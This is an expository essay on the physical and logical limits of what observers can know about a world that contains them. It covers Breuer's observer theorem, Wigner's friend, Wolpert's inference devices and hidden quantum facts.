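Whatever we know must be recorded in our own state, which here includes our brains, notes and instruments. If two states of the world differ only outside us, our own state is the same in both, and so is everything we could report. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) states the theorem in this form.

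Suppose a world contains only a lamp, which is on or off, and an observer with one bit of memory. If the measurement works, the memory reads "on" when the lamp is on. But the memory can also read "on" when the lamp is off, because the measurement went wrong. The memory is the same in both cases, so the observer can't tell from it whether the measurement worked. A second observer could check, but the theorem then applies to the larger world that includes the second observer.

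The theorem assumes that the world has two possible states that differ only outside the observer. If the laws guaranteed that the memory always matched the lamp, the observer could distinguish all the possible states. The theorem also concerns certainty, so someone with a reliable instrument can still be 99.9% sure that the lamp is on, which is usually all a scientist wants.

In *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel* (1999), Breuer asked whether self-reference lies behind both Gödel's theorem and the problem of measurement in quantum mechanics. His own theorem requires only that the system contain the observer and something else besides, so it doesn't need anything like the sentence G.

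In quantum mechanics, the limit can also affect probabilities. The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory who measures whether a particle's spin is up or down. If we apply quantum theory to the whole laboratory, we get a combination of "spin up, and the friend saw up" and "spin down, and the friend saw down". In principle, Wigner could test for this combination from outside. The test would always succeed if the laboratory were in the combined state, but only half the time if it were in one state or the other, with equal probability.

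Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, argues that the friend can't tell these two situations apart, because the friend's part of the laboratory has the same statistics in both. Wigner could tell them apart.

Breuer's argument depends on how we describe the friend. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that the usual formula gives the right statistics over many runs but may be wrong for a single run. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) also rejects Breuer's conclusion. This dispute about quantum measurement doesn't affect the lamp example.

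### Two devices that try to predict each other

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found limits that apply to prediction, observation and memory. His "inference device" has a setup, which includes everything we do to prepare it, and gives the answer "yes" or "no". It can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" Wolpert assumes nothing about the laws of physics or what the device can compute.

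Every such device fails on some question. The simplest is "Will this device answer 'no'?" Whichever answer the device gives is wrong, even if someone has programmed the correct answer into it.

The question can also be asked without mentioning the display. Suppose the world is deterministic and different states today always lead to different states tomorrow. We can then ask whether tomorrow's state of the universe will be one of those that follow from the device displaying "no" today. This question is about the whole universe tomorrow, but it has the same answer as the question about the display. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) traces these results to the ancient liar paradox.

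Wolpert also proved that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose Alice and Bob have two such devices. If Alice's device can infer the answer Bob's gives, she can choose a setup that makes her device give the same answer as his. If Bob's device can infer the answer Alice's gives, he can choose a setup that makes his device give the opposite answer to hers. If they make these choices at the same time, the two answers must be both the same and different, which is impossible.

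One device may still be able to infer the other. Two devices may also be able to infer each other if Alice's choice of setup limits Bob's, because the contradictory pair of setups may then never occur. A related result, which Wolpert jokingly called part of a "monotheism theorem", is that no two devices can each fully emulate the other.

The limit remains if the devices are only usually right. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is always being right. If each device has two setups and a separate coin toss chooses the setup of each, the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both devices can have an accuracy of 1/2, which means each is right three quarters of the time on average. If one is always right about the other, the other can only guess. Wolpert left for later work the case of devices that infer the probability of an event instead of whether it happens.

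### Whether any fact is hidden from everyone

Wolpert proved that for every quantity, some device can infer it, but this result is weak because his definition of inference is very generous. In his proof, each useful setup occurs in only one possible history of the universe, and the device always answers "no". For the question "Is it raining?", we choose a setup that occurs only in a dry history, and for "Is it dry?", one that occurs only in a rainy history. The answer is correct both times, but nobody has found out anything about the weather. The generous definition does strengthen Wolpert's impossibility theorems, since devices can't achieve even this much.

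There is good reason to think that these arguments don't make any present fact of classical physics unmeasurable by every observer. If two classical states of the world differ, they differ somewhere, and an observer there could in principle detect the difference. But no observer can know everything at once. A team that shares its records counts as one larger observer, so Breuer's theorem applies to it too.

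Facts about the past can disappear in some worlds. Svozil discusses machines whose starting state we may be unable to find by experiment, even if we know exactly how they work. Suppose a box has three states and three buttons. Pressing button 1 makes a light flash if the box was in state 1, and leaves the box in state 1 either way. The other buttons work the same way. If we press button 1 and see no flash, the box was in state 2 or 3, but pressing more buttons won't tell us which. Someone who had looked inside beforehand would know. If the box were the whole world and nobody had a record, the answer would be lost to everyone. This happens because the box's rules erase information, which the known fundamental laws don't seem to do, except perhaps in quantum measurement.

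The whole universe is a special case because nobody can observe it from outside, as Wigner observes the laboratory. In quantum mechanics, this could hide a present fact from everyone. Consider three particles, each of which can be 0 or 1, and two possible states of all three together:

000 + 111 and 000 − 111.

Any measurement on one or two of the particles gives each outcome the same probability in both states. Only a measurement that involves all three can reveal the sign. If these particles were the entire universe, an observer made of one or two of them would be in the same state whatever the sign was, so by Breuer's theorem that observer could not know the sign.

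The sign need not remain hidden. The particles could interact so that the first one ends up as 0 if the sign was plus and as 1 if it was minus. The other two end up as 0 in either case, so any observer made of them would lose its earlier records. Physicists disagree about whether the universe as a whole has a quantum state, and without one there would be no such sign to know. If it has one, entanglement prevents observers inside the universe from reading the sign. This limit doesn't come from Gödel's or Turing's theorems, since a short calculation gives the probability of every measurement result for three particles.
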